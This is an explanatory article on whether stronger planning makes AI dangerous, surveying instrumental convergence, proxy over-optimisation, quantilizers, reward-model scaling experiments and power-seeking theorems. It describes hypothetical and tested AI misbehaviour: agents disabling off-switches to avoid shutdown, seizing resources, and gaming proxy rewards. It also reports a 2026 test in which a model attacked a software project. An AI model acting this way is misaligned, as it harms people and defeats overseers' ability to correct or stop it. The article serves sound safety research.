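# Does better planning alone make AI systems dangerous?

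## The claim and the argument for it

People who study risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about whether a system could become dangerous simply by getting better at planning. Those who think it could argue that a capable enough planner will tend to bring about outcomes that harm people, even if nobody gave it a harmful goal. They say a loosely specified goal is enough, because the most effective ways of reaching it may destroy things that were left out of the goal.

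*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone asks a superintelligent AI system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. The system reads all the biomedical literature within hours and comes up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because mass human trials are the fastest way to test the compounds. Given the same request, a weak planner could do little more than search the literature and rank known compounds for laboratory tests, and its worst mistake would be a list of useless compounds. The request specifies a cure and speed but omits the consent and survival of the test subjects, and only the strong planner finds the plan that exploits this omission.

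Thorstad tried the example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available. He asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. A system can therefore pursue a goal that differs from the literal words of a request, and in this case the difference was good for humans. But the reply is only direct evidence of what the model writes when asked, and is weaker evidence of the plans a much stronger system would carry out.

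### Terms

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. A planner is an agent that uses a model of how the world responds to work out sequences of actions, called plans, and ranks their results by a standard called the objective. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes two common versions. In the simpler one, designers supply a cost function and a test for the goal, and the program finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions that passes the test. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from trial and reward, designers supply a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The system then learns a way of acting that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one time step. With γ at 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one. With γ at 0.99, it counts for about nine tenths. The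 discount factor therefore sets the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the planner counts consequences.

Planning capability is how well a system finds action sequences that bring about a chosen result. It grows with wider search, a longer horizon, a better model of the world and more available actions. A related idea, optimisation pressure, is how strongly a process selects the highest-scoring plans from those it could have produced. Planning is only one ability among several. Russell points out that a chess program plans very well but cannot remember at all, while a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan. What a system can plan also depends heavily on what its world model covers. In his 2023 essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, observes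 that the Go program AlphaGo reasons only about positions on a Go board. Its plans therefore cannot involve people, however deeply it searches.

An objective is incomplete when it leaves out some of the things people care about. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* gives the example of a runner whose final goal is to complete a marathon and whose instrumental goals include buying new shoes and building up stamina. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. A survivable outcome is a future in which humans are still alive, whether or not they flourish or hold any power.

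"Hostile" describes the effect on humans and implies no malice. MIRI's *The Problem* compares the AI's attitude towards humans to that of builders towards crabgrass on a construction site. It also gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which captures its opponent's pieces because this helps it win, not out of hatred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses how AI might end or permanently cripple civilisation, likewise holds that the risk need not depend on consciousness, hostility or any intention to do harm.

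### Origins

Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk in Manchester that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The modern argument owes more to the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will develop certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

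Omohundro's favourite example was a chess-playing robot, which he described in a March 2008 conference talk and later published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). If the robot improves its own algorithms, it plays better for the rest of its existence, so self-improvement ranks high among its options. Changing its goal would ruin all its later play as judged by its current goal, so it has reason to make that goal explicit and protect it. The robot can't play chess without power, so it scores plans that end in shutdown very low. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess doesn't account for harm to whoever holds those resources now. Omohundro later condensed the point about shutdown in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

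Omohundro also thought that self-improvement would push systems towards consistent, goal-maximising behaviour. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up resources for no gain by its own standards. A system that could inspect itself would tend to remove such flaws, provided the repair did not take too many resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into the form that most later writers use. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he defended two theses, both of which use "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a system could plan superbly and have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal. Bostrom allowed for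 some weak constraints, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent. The thesis claims only that such combinations are possible, so it leaves open which goals engineers will produce and how easily they could produce a particular one.

The instrumental convergence thesis is about the means by which agents pursue their final goals. Bostrom called an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such values. He listed self-preservation, preserving final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. An AI that computes pi would have reason to gather matter for computers and to remove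 threats to itself, and humans are both a possible threat and a source of matter. It might cooperate with humans for as long as doing so produced more digits. But Bostrom noted that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks efficient technology for acquiring resources, and that rivals of similar strength may leave it no resources to take.

Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's definition. The first is that certain means would help with many goals, and the second is that many agents would pursue those means. An argument for catastrophe requires the stronger claim that agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that most of the means on lists like Bostrom's are forms of power or ways of getting it, which is why later writers often discuss only "power-seeking".

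### The five premises

Writers divide the argument differently. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises, two of which concern whether people will be able to build such systems and have strong incentives to do so. Katja Grace and colleagues, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024), use three steps and take superhuman AI as an assumption. If one leaves aside whether and when such systems will exist, the part that concerns planning comes to this:

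1. Better planners can reach a wider range of outcomes.
2. Their objectives leave out much of what humans need.
3. For most objectives, the most effective plans gain power and remove obstacles.
4. Few of the outcomes reached in this way are survivable.
5. Training does not reliably steer the planner to the exceptions.

The premise about a wider range of outcomes is the least controversial, and it implies that incompetence protects people. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained, random neural network. It falls over and stays there. An agent that took random actions while maintaining an energy grid's software would struggle even to get a code change accepted. But a superintelligent robot with an equally arbitrary objective could rearrange the world into whatever states scored well. MIRI adds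 that long tasks in an unpredictable world require a system to anticipate obstacles and persist despite them, which would mean that skill at long tasks comes with the stubborn pursuit of a goal.

The usual argument that objectives will be incomplete is that it is difficult to write down what people want. Russell thinks a complete specification is feasible for an artificial world such as a Go board but very unlikely for the real one. AI Impacts gives the example of an advanced system whose sole objective is to increase a company's revenue. The system might serve the company well for some time while accumulating resources and obeying laws only where breaking them cost too much. But incompleteness comes in degrees, and Thorstad observes that a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned without endangering anybody. The argument therefore works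 only if the objectives ignore human survival or let other goals outweigh it.

Russell's coffee-fetching robot is the standard example of the premise about power. The robot disables its own off-switch because it cannot fetch coffee once switched off, even though no one made survival part of its objective. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since tried to prove theorems about what is useful for most goals in simplified models. AI Impacts challenges the premise by pointing to horses, which pursue their own goals and have great economic value but do not zealously optimise anything. Useful AI systems might be similar, in which case they would not follow the most effective plan for an objective.

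The fourth premise depends on how narrow the conditions for human life are. MIRI argues that people need air, water, sunlight and food, all of which contain matter or energy with other uses. Self-replicating machinery that grew exponentially could also make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste and heat alone. MIRI infers that humans could not survive in most of the world states a superintelligent system might try to produce. Carlsmith's argument requires less, because the catastrophe it describes is permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a higher requirement for anyone who predicts a final end to humanity. They must explain how every chance of recovery is permanently lost, since recovery may be possible even after a severe disaster.

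According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not produce good goals by itself, but developers also train their systems to behave well. MIRI replies that training selects for behaviour and leaves the underlying goals unpredictable. It draws an analogy with evolution, which selected for reproduction and gave humans a taste for sugar and fat that guided them well until they invented junk food. Tarsney's version of the argument requires only that developers could not be extremely confident, before deployment, that they had removed the default tendency. He is unsure whether removing it will be hard. Thorstad, citing work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, thinks that language models already understand morality and human instructions too well to make the crude errors in the classic examples.

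People who accept the outline can still disagree widely about how strong the argument is. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. The estimates concern different events, and Carlsmith's includes the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070, but these differences explain only part of the gap.

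### Two readings of "alone"

The claim that better planning alone makes AI dangerous can mean two things. The strong version is that capability is enough to cause harm, whatever the system's goals and training. The weak version is that capability allows an existing flaw in the objective to cause great harm, when the same flaw would have done little damage in a less capable system.

Bensinger comes closest to the strong reading. He thinks the danger lies in the action sequences that achieve very hard things, and so in the task itself. He expects that a plan drawn at random from those that succeed at some superhuman technological feat would kill everyone. But he adds the premise that current training methods are on course to produce systems more like random plans than like the plans of brilliant humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lean the same way in *Instrumental Convergence*, a supplement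 to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if developers race to build superintelligences that do not care about people, the outcome depends little on the details of the goal. But they also say that a superintelligence that did care about people is possible. Omohundro says the drives he describes appear in advanced systems "of any design" unless designers counteract them.

Russell states the weak reading most plainly. He argues that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. Carlsmith's argument also fits the weak reading, since each harmful step in it occurs because of problems with the systems' objectives. So does the work of Marklund and colleagues, who study agents with a fixed objective that scores outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. They prove that, under certain conditions,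 such an agent produces catastrophe once it is capable enough, and that limiting its capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rejects the strong reading. It finds no universal sequence from capability to existential harm, and it attributes the danger from a misaligned system to a combination of factors, including its autonomy, its persistence and the access people give it.

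## Strong optimisation of an incomplete objective

On the weak reading, better planning makes a nearly harmless flaw in the objective very damaging. Researchers often explain this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Among ordinary plans, a sensible score usually rises along with what people want, so choosing higher-scoring plans helps at first. But as the search continues, the harmless improvements run out, and plans increasingly raise the score by using up things it leaves out.

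### A model of shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A human cares about L features of the world, called attributes, and the state of the world is a list of how much of each there is. The human's utility U rises with every attribute. The possible states s are those that satisfy a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so when C(s) = 0, the world can have more of one only by having less of another. The human can change the world only through a robot, and gives it a proxy utility function that counts J < L of the attributes. The robot then moves the world through possible states until the proxy reaches its highest value or grows without limit.

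Each attribute also has a minimum. The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, use the room this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled. The proof does not assume that the robot has any aim concerning the missing attribute.

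For example, suppose that three goods share 12 units of a resource, so that a + b + c = 12. Human welfare is ln a + ln b + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra unit of a good worth less than the one before. The proxy is ln a + ln b. A robot that starts from (2, 2, 8) and keeps raising the proxy could pass through these states:

| State (a, b, c) | Proxy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
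| (2, 2, 8) | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| (5.5, 5.5, 1) | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| (5.95, 5.95, 0.1) | 3.57 | 1.26 |

The first step raises welfare because c had more than its share of the resource. Welfare peaks at (4, 4, 4) and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising. In the last step, the proxy gains 0.16 and welfare loses 2.15. As c approaches zero, welfare falls without limit, although the proxy can never exceed 3.58. A robot too weak to get past (4, 4, 4) would look perfectly aligned, and its designers would have no warning of what a stronger robot would do with the same proxy.

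Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity takes more effort to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises this proxy, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

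Falling short of the best state need not be a disaster, or even a loss. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing an agent's results with two values. The baseline value is what people would have if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, which is roughly a world without the benefits of past human effort. An agent does harm when its results fall below the baseline, and the harm is more catastrophic the closer they come to the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase does very little harm on this scale. In the worked example the baseline is 3.47, so (5.5, 5.5, 1) is only slightly harmful, while (5.95, 5.95, 0.1) is far worse. The paper deliberately doesn't use the worst possible result as a reference point, because only a malicious agent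 would aim for it.

### When the result holds

The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. First, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. This roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must have a low enough minimum. If both conditions hold, the loss occurs whatever optimisation method the robot uses.

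Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses. In the worked example, the sensitivity of each good is 1 divided by its quantity. At the start it is 0.5 for a and b and 0.125 for c, so taking from c to increase a and b raises utility. At (4, 4, 4) all three are equal. By the last row of the table it is about 0.17 for a and b and 10 for c, but the robot is still taking from c.

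The loss of welfare depends on these conditions. If welfare were a + b + c, it would stay at 12 however the robot divided the resource. If a law kept c at 2 or above, the robot would finish at (5, 5, 2) with welfare of 3.91, which is higher than at the start. Welfare drops below its starting value only when c falls under about 1.07. Many things people need are similarly protected by laws, physical barriers or the difficulty of using them up. A more capable planner can get round more of these protections, which in the model amounts to lowering the minimum on c.

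The theorem also assumes that the proxy gives the missing attributes no weight. If the proxy instead counts c at half its proper weight, the robot stops at (4.8, 4.8, 2.4), where welfare is 4.01, close to the best possible. At a tenth of the proper weight, it stops at about (5.71, 5.71, 0.57), where welfare is 2.93. That is worse than the start, but the loss is limited however well the robot plans. So a rough objective that includes every attribute can be much safer than a precise one that omits one, which fits Thorstad's green tea example.

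Small errors in weight can still do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a terminal goal, worth a large reward M, or an instrumental goal that is useful only as a step towards it. After each visit to the terminal goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of M/20 for being at the instrumental goal. The agent then gets the highest average score by staying at the instrumental goal forever and never collecting the real reward. The long horizon causes this failure, because a small reward collected at every step adds up to more than a large one collected rarely.

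In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about what the designer really wants a proxy objective must contain to be safe. This information, measured in bits, cannot exceed the length of the message in which the designer describes those wants, whether the message is code or a set of human choices from which a neural network learns. Under their conditions, a proxy that was safe for a sufficiently capable agent would need an impractically large number of bits, even if it were learned from data. This conclusion relies heavily on their assumption that the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing to people, while the present state of the world is worth much more.

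Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the robot keep every attribute missing from the proxy as it is. In the worked example this would fix c at 8, and the robot could then change nothing for better or worse, because (2, 2) is already the best way to divide the remaining 4 units. Protecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed would also be difficult in practice. The other remedy is for the human to update the proxy as the world changes. This fails if the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, because the human can then stay safe only by switching it off at once. If the robot never wastes resources, however, the human can keep gaining by choosing the attributes that matter most at each point.

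In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the human has the robot trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and leave the rest alone. In the worked example, the robot would first trade a against c with b fixed at 2, reaching (5, 2, 5), and further trades would bring it to (4, 4, 4). This works only if the robot changes the world no faster than people can respond and does not stop them from changing the proxy. Better planning puts both requirements at risk, since a stronger planner can act faster and may find that it would score higher on the current proxy by keeping that proxy in place.

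### Searching less hard

Designers can also keep the proxy and limit how strongly the system optimises it. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed doing this with an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a person could try, weighted by how likely the person would be to try them. It ranks these plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best one. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of the proposal, gives the main guarantee, which is that the expected cost of using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of picking a plan from the base distribution. The limit is therefore 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%.

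The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the probability and scales up what remains, so a plan with base probability p ends up with at most p/q. The expected harm, which is the sum of each plan's probability times its harm, is therefore at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms the designers did not think of.

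Suppose that one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a catastrophic plan. If it picks from the top millionth, the chance could be as high as 1, because those plans might all be catastrophic.

This bound is the maximum chance of choosing a catastrophic plan. The chance reaches 1 in 10,000 only if every catastrophic plan scores in the top 1%. If a plan's score had nothing to do with whether it was catastrophic, the chance would stay at one in a million even for very small values of q. If catastrophic plans all scored badly, it would be zero. The calculation shows how quickly one reason for trusting strong optimisers disappears as the search gets harder. It cannot show that they are dangerous, because it does not establish whether catastrophic plans actually score well.

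The guarantee is also least useful for very hard tasks, where people would most want it. If only one plan in a billion from the base distribution achieved such a task, a quantilizer would need a q of around a billionth to succeed reliably, and the ceiling would then be far above 1. MIRI adds that much depends on how designers specify the base distribution, and that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. They also do badly in repeated games. An agent that makes ten choices, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

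In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examined when the guarantee applies. He divided the true reward into an explicit part, which the agent can see, and an implicit part, which it can learn about only from human demonstrations. Quantilizers offer the best guarantee if the implicit part cannot rise above a fixed limit, so that the proxy mostly overestimates the true reward. If the proxy may underestimate it, either copying the demonstrations or optimising the proxy outright offers a better guarantee.

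Carey also tested agents in three simulated environments, and full optimisers exploited the proxy in all of them. A car that earned reward for moving right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish line, a one-legged robot that earned reward for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers got a better true score than the optimisers every time. Compared with agents that copied the human players, quantilizers did clearly better only with the one-legged robot, at the strictest setting, and somewhat worse in the other two environments.

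### Experiments on capability and pressure

In the early 2020s, researchers began to measure how often stronger optimisation makes outcomes worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained reinforcement learning agents on nine faulty proxies for the true reward in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable mainly by using larger neural networks, but also by training them longer, giving them finer control over their actions or letting them observe more accurately. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward. With four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues called a phase transition.

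An agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the agent for average speed as a proxy. Agents with smaller neural networks let the car join, which slightly slowed the traffic, while those with larger networks stopped it on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down. But it also raised the average journey time, because the stopped car never arrived. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little reason to expect this.

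The nine cases also support the point about weights. Four of the proxies included everything in the true reward but got the importance of some part wrong, and only one of these made the true reward fall. The other five replaced what the designers wanted with something else or measured it in only some places, and four of these five made the true reward fall. In Riverraid, larger networks trained on a faulty proxy improved the true score, because the skills that raised one also raised the other. Nine cases are too few to establish a rate, and the experimenters chose what counted as the true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network kept hospital use and restrictions low by acting early. This counted as a failure because the true reward also included the political cost of imposing restrictions before there were clear signs of infection.

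Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Like a quantilizer, best-of-n sampling limits how much more likely any answer can become, in this case to at most n times its original probability.

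Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation moved the language model from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the change in the gold score closely followed these formulas, in which α and β are constants that depend on the proxy reward model:

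- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In both cases the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. Simple search of this kind increases d slowly, because the KL divergence, d², is only ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 60,000 answers instead of 1,000 raises d from about 2.4 to 3.2.

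An imperfect proxy does not have to cause such a fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true score, which therefore keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends critically on how common very large errors are. When they are common enough, a strong search tends to find them, and optimising the proxy can lower the true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

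Larger reward models gave better gold scores, but a larger language model did not over-optimise more, which complicates the claim about capability. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence in models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The harm depended on how far training had optimised against the proxy, and the model's general ability made little difference. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model and warned that their formulas might not hold for systems able to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

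*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits newer methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length did not solve over-optimisation in these methods and may have made it worse. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Gao and colleagues had derived a similar pattern from their formula, in which the gain from k rounds of retraining is proportional to log k, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two.

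Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. They found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons closely fitted this relationship. K should therefore grow in proportion to log M, so doubling the K that a thousand comparisons justify would take about a million comparisons. This result is an empirical counterpart to the argument that safe objectives for very capable agents need impractical amounts of information, although it concerns the quality of chatbot answers rather than catastrophe.

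Researchers do not yet know whether the problem generally gets worse as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects the published trends and finds mixed results. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more. But larger reward models led to better true scores, and when trained with methods that use no separate reward model, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Most of the comparisons cover only two to five model sizes from one family. They do not support a law that greater capability always makes a flawed objective more harmful.

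### Whether common sense solves the problem

The argument so far assumes that the system optimises a proxy. Thorstad, drawing on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, objects that people will not need to write out advanced systems' goals as crude formulas, because these systems will read an instruction as a sensible person would and fill in what it leaves out, as GPT-4o did with Russell's request for a cancer cure.

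Thorstad, who also disputes the theorems about power, accepts that training can go wrong in small ways. He mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in an environment full of keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. But he argues that such errors become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations, and that no known error is nearly serious enough to cause a catastrophe. He describes two kinds of error that would be serious enough. An agent might place far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss. In the worked example, the first error corresponds to giving c almost no weight.

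Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model partly supports his view. Common sense would put the missing attributes back into the objective, and the strongest possible planner in the model still did well when c had half its proper weight. If common sense is really part of what a system aims at, it need not be perfect to prevent the worst results.

The reply is that a system can understand an intention without acting on it. Knowledge of what people want is part of the system's model of the world, and a planner can use that knowledge to pursue some other objective. It may even help the planner get a high score from a human judge while doing something the judge would reject. A system can also state the right moral reason when asked and then act against it. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, although when asked separately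 it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

The common sense a system learns from people is also an approximation, and a strong search can exploit its errors. The reward models in the experiments by Gao and colleagues were language models trained to predict preferences, and optimising against them still reversed the benefit. Those reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones were less affected. Better understanding therefore seems to allow more optimisation before the benefit reverses, though no experiment described here shows that it removes the limit.

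Thorstad's test of GPT-4o also applied almost no optimisation pressure, since reading a model's first answer is best-of-n sampling with n equal to 1. A more informative test would take a model that gives the sensible answer, train it for a long time with rewards for finding cures quickly, and then see which plans it carried out. The outcome would depend on whether the training also rewarded the model for protecting its test subjects, and on how reliably human or automated graders could tell when it had failed to protect them.

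## Theorems on whether most goals favour power

An incomplete objective is most dangerous if the best way to pursue it is to gain power and remove obstacles. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that this is true of most goals, but they relied mainly on examples such as the chess robot, which cannot show how common the pattern is. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in many simplified environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

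### A model with two rooms

Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent's choices. It has a finite number of states and actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Turner and colleagues study optimal policies, which earn the highest possible discounted reward, so their agents plan perfectly and know exactly how the environment works.

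In the main example, an agent makes one irreversible choice between shutting down, entering a room on the left and entering a room on the right. Shutdown is a single state that lasts forever. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, L1 and L2 on the left and R1 and R2 on the right. In the right room, the agent can stay in either inner state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in L1, but from L2 it must go straight back to L1.

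Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s by this formula:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for s itself, V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s onwards, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the rest into a weighted average of future rewards, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. A state therefore has high power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

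Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After shutdown, the agent receives one such number forever, so the power of that state is 1/2. From R1, the agent can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, which is 2/3 on average. For a far-sighted agent, the power of L1 is in between, at about 0.58, because the agent can visit L2 only every other step even when L2 has the higher reward.

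### What "most" means

These figures depend on the assumption that rewards are independent and random. Someone who thought the agent's goal was probably to be in the shutdown state would calculate that shutdown had the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a comparison that does not depend on any one view of which goals are likely.

They begin by listing an agent's options. For each policy, they work out the discounted number of visits to every state. With γ at 0.5, an agent that stays in L1 visits it 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 times. An agent that starts in L1 and alternates with L2 visits L1 1.33 times and L2 0.67 times. A policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state.

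A set of options A contains a copy of a set B if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every option in B into an option in A. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns both of the left room's options into options in the right room. The right room also lets the agent move to R2 and stay there, which no option in the left room matches. So the right room contains a copy of the left room, but not vice versa.

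Turner and colleagues define "most" using orbits. An orbit is the set of all reward functions that can be made by shuffling one reward function's numbers among the states. Most reward functions favour going right over going left if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour right as favour left.

The proof pairs up the members of each orbit. If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes right strictly better, because the right room now offers at least as much as the left room did before, and the left room offers no more than the right room did. Every reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right. The argument works for any discount factor and does not depend on what the states represent.

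"At least as many" is a weak requirement because a tie satisfies it. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to all the others has eight relabelled versions. Three favour left, three favour right, one favours shutdown, and one puts the reward on the starting state, which makes the agent indifferent. With independent random rewards, right is favoured more often than left. A very far-sighted agent would go right for about 47% of reward functions, go left for 29% and shut down for 24%, so most goals in this environment favour avoiding shutdown.

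The theorems also do not make power-seeking optimal by definition. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go either to a place from which it can reach three final states or to one from which it can reach only two of them. With random rewards, the first place has more power (3/4 versus 2/3). But for two thirds of reward functions, the best final state can be reached from both places, so going to the one with more power would be a detour.

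### How the horizon changes the count

An example with two doors shows the effect of planning further ahead. One door opens onto a single final state, where the agent stays forever. The other opens onto a corridor, from which the agent can reach any of nine final states. Each of these states, including the corridor, has an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

With γ at 0, the agent considers only the next state, so it compares the single final state with the corridor. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the agent chooses the corridor half the time. With γ close to 1, the corridor's own reward hardly matters and the agent heads for the best of the ten final states. Nine of them lie beyond the corridor, so the agent chooses the corridor nine times in ten. For values of γ in between, the chance that it chooses the corridor is 0.5(1 − γ) + 0.9γ, where 0.5 is the average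 reward of the corridor and 0.9 that of the best of nine final states.

| Discount factor γ | Chance of choosing the corridor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 89.6% |
| Approaching 1 | 90% |

The range of goals is the same in every row, so the longer horizon alone makes the agent favour the door with more options. But the effect depends on the rewards being independent. If the agent valued all nine states beyond the corridor equally, they would count as one option, and it would choose the corridor half the time at every horizon.

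The theorem about copies does not cover the two doors, because the agent reaches the single final state one step sooner than it could reach any of the others. Turner and colleagues have a separate theorem for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to γ = 1. Only the states these agents settle in affect that average, and they tend to settle where the environment offers more places to do so. They also tend not to stay in any one state forever if they have alternatives. A robot might still pause in the middle of a room on its way elsewhere, but it tends to avoid shutdown because it could never leave.

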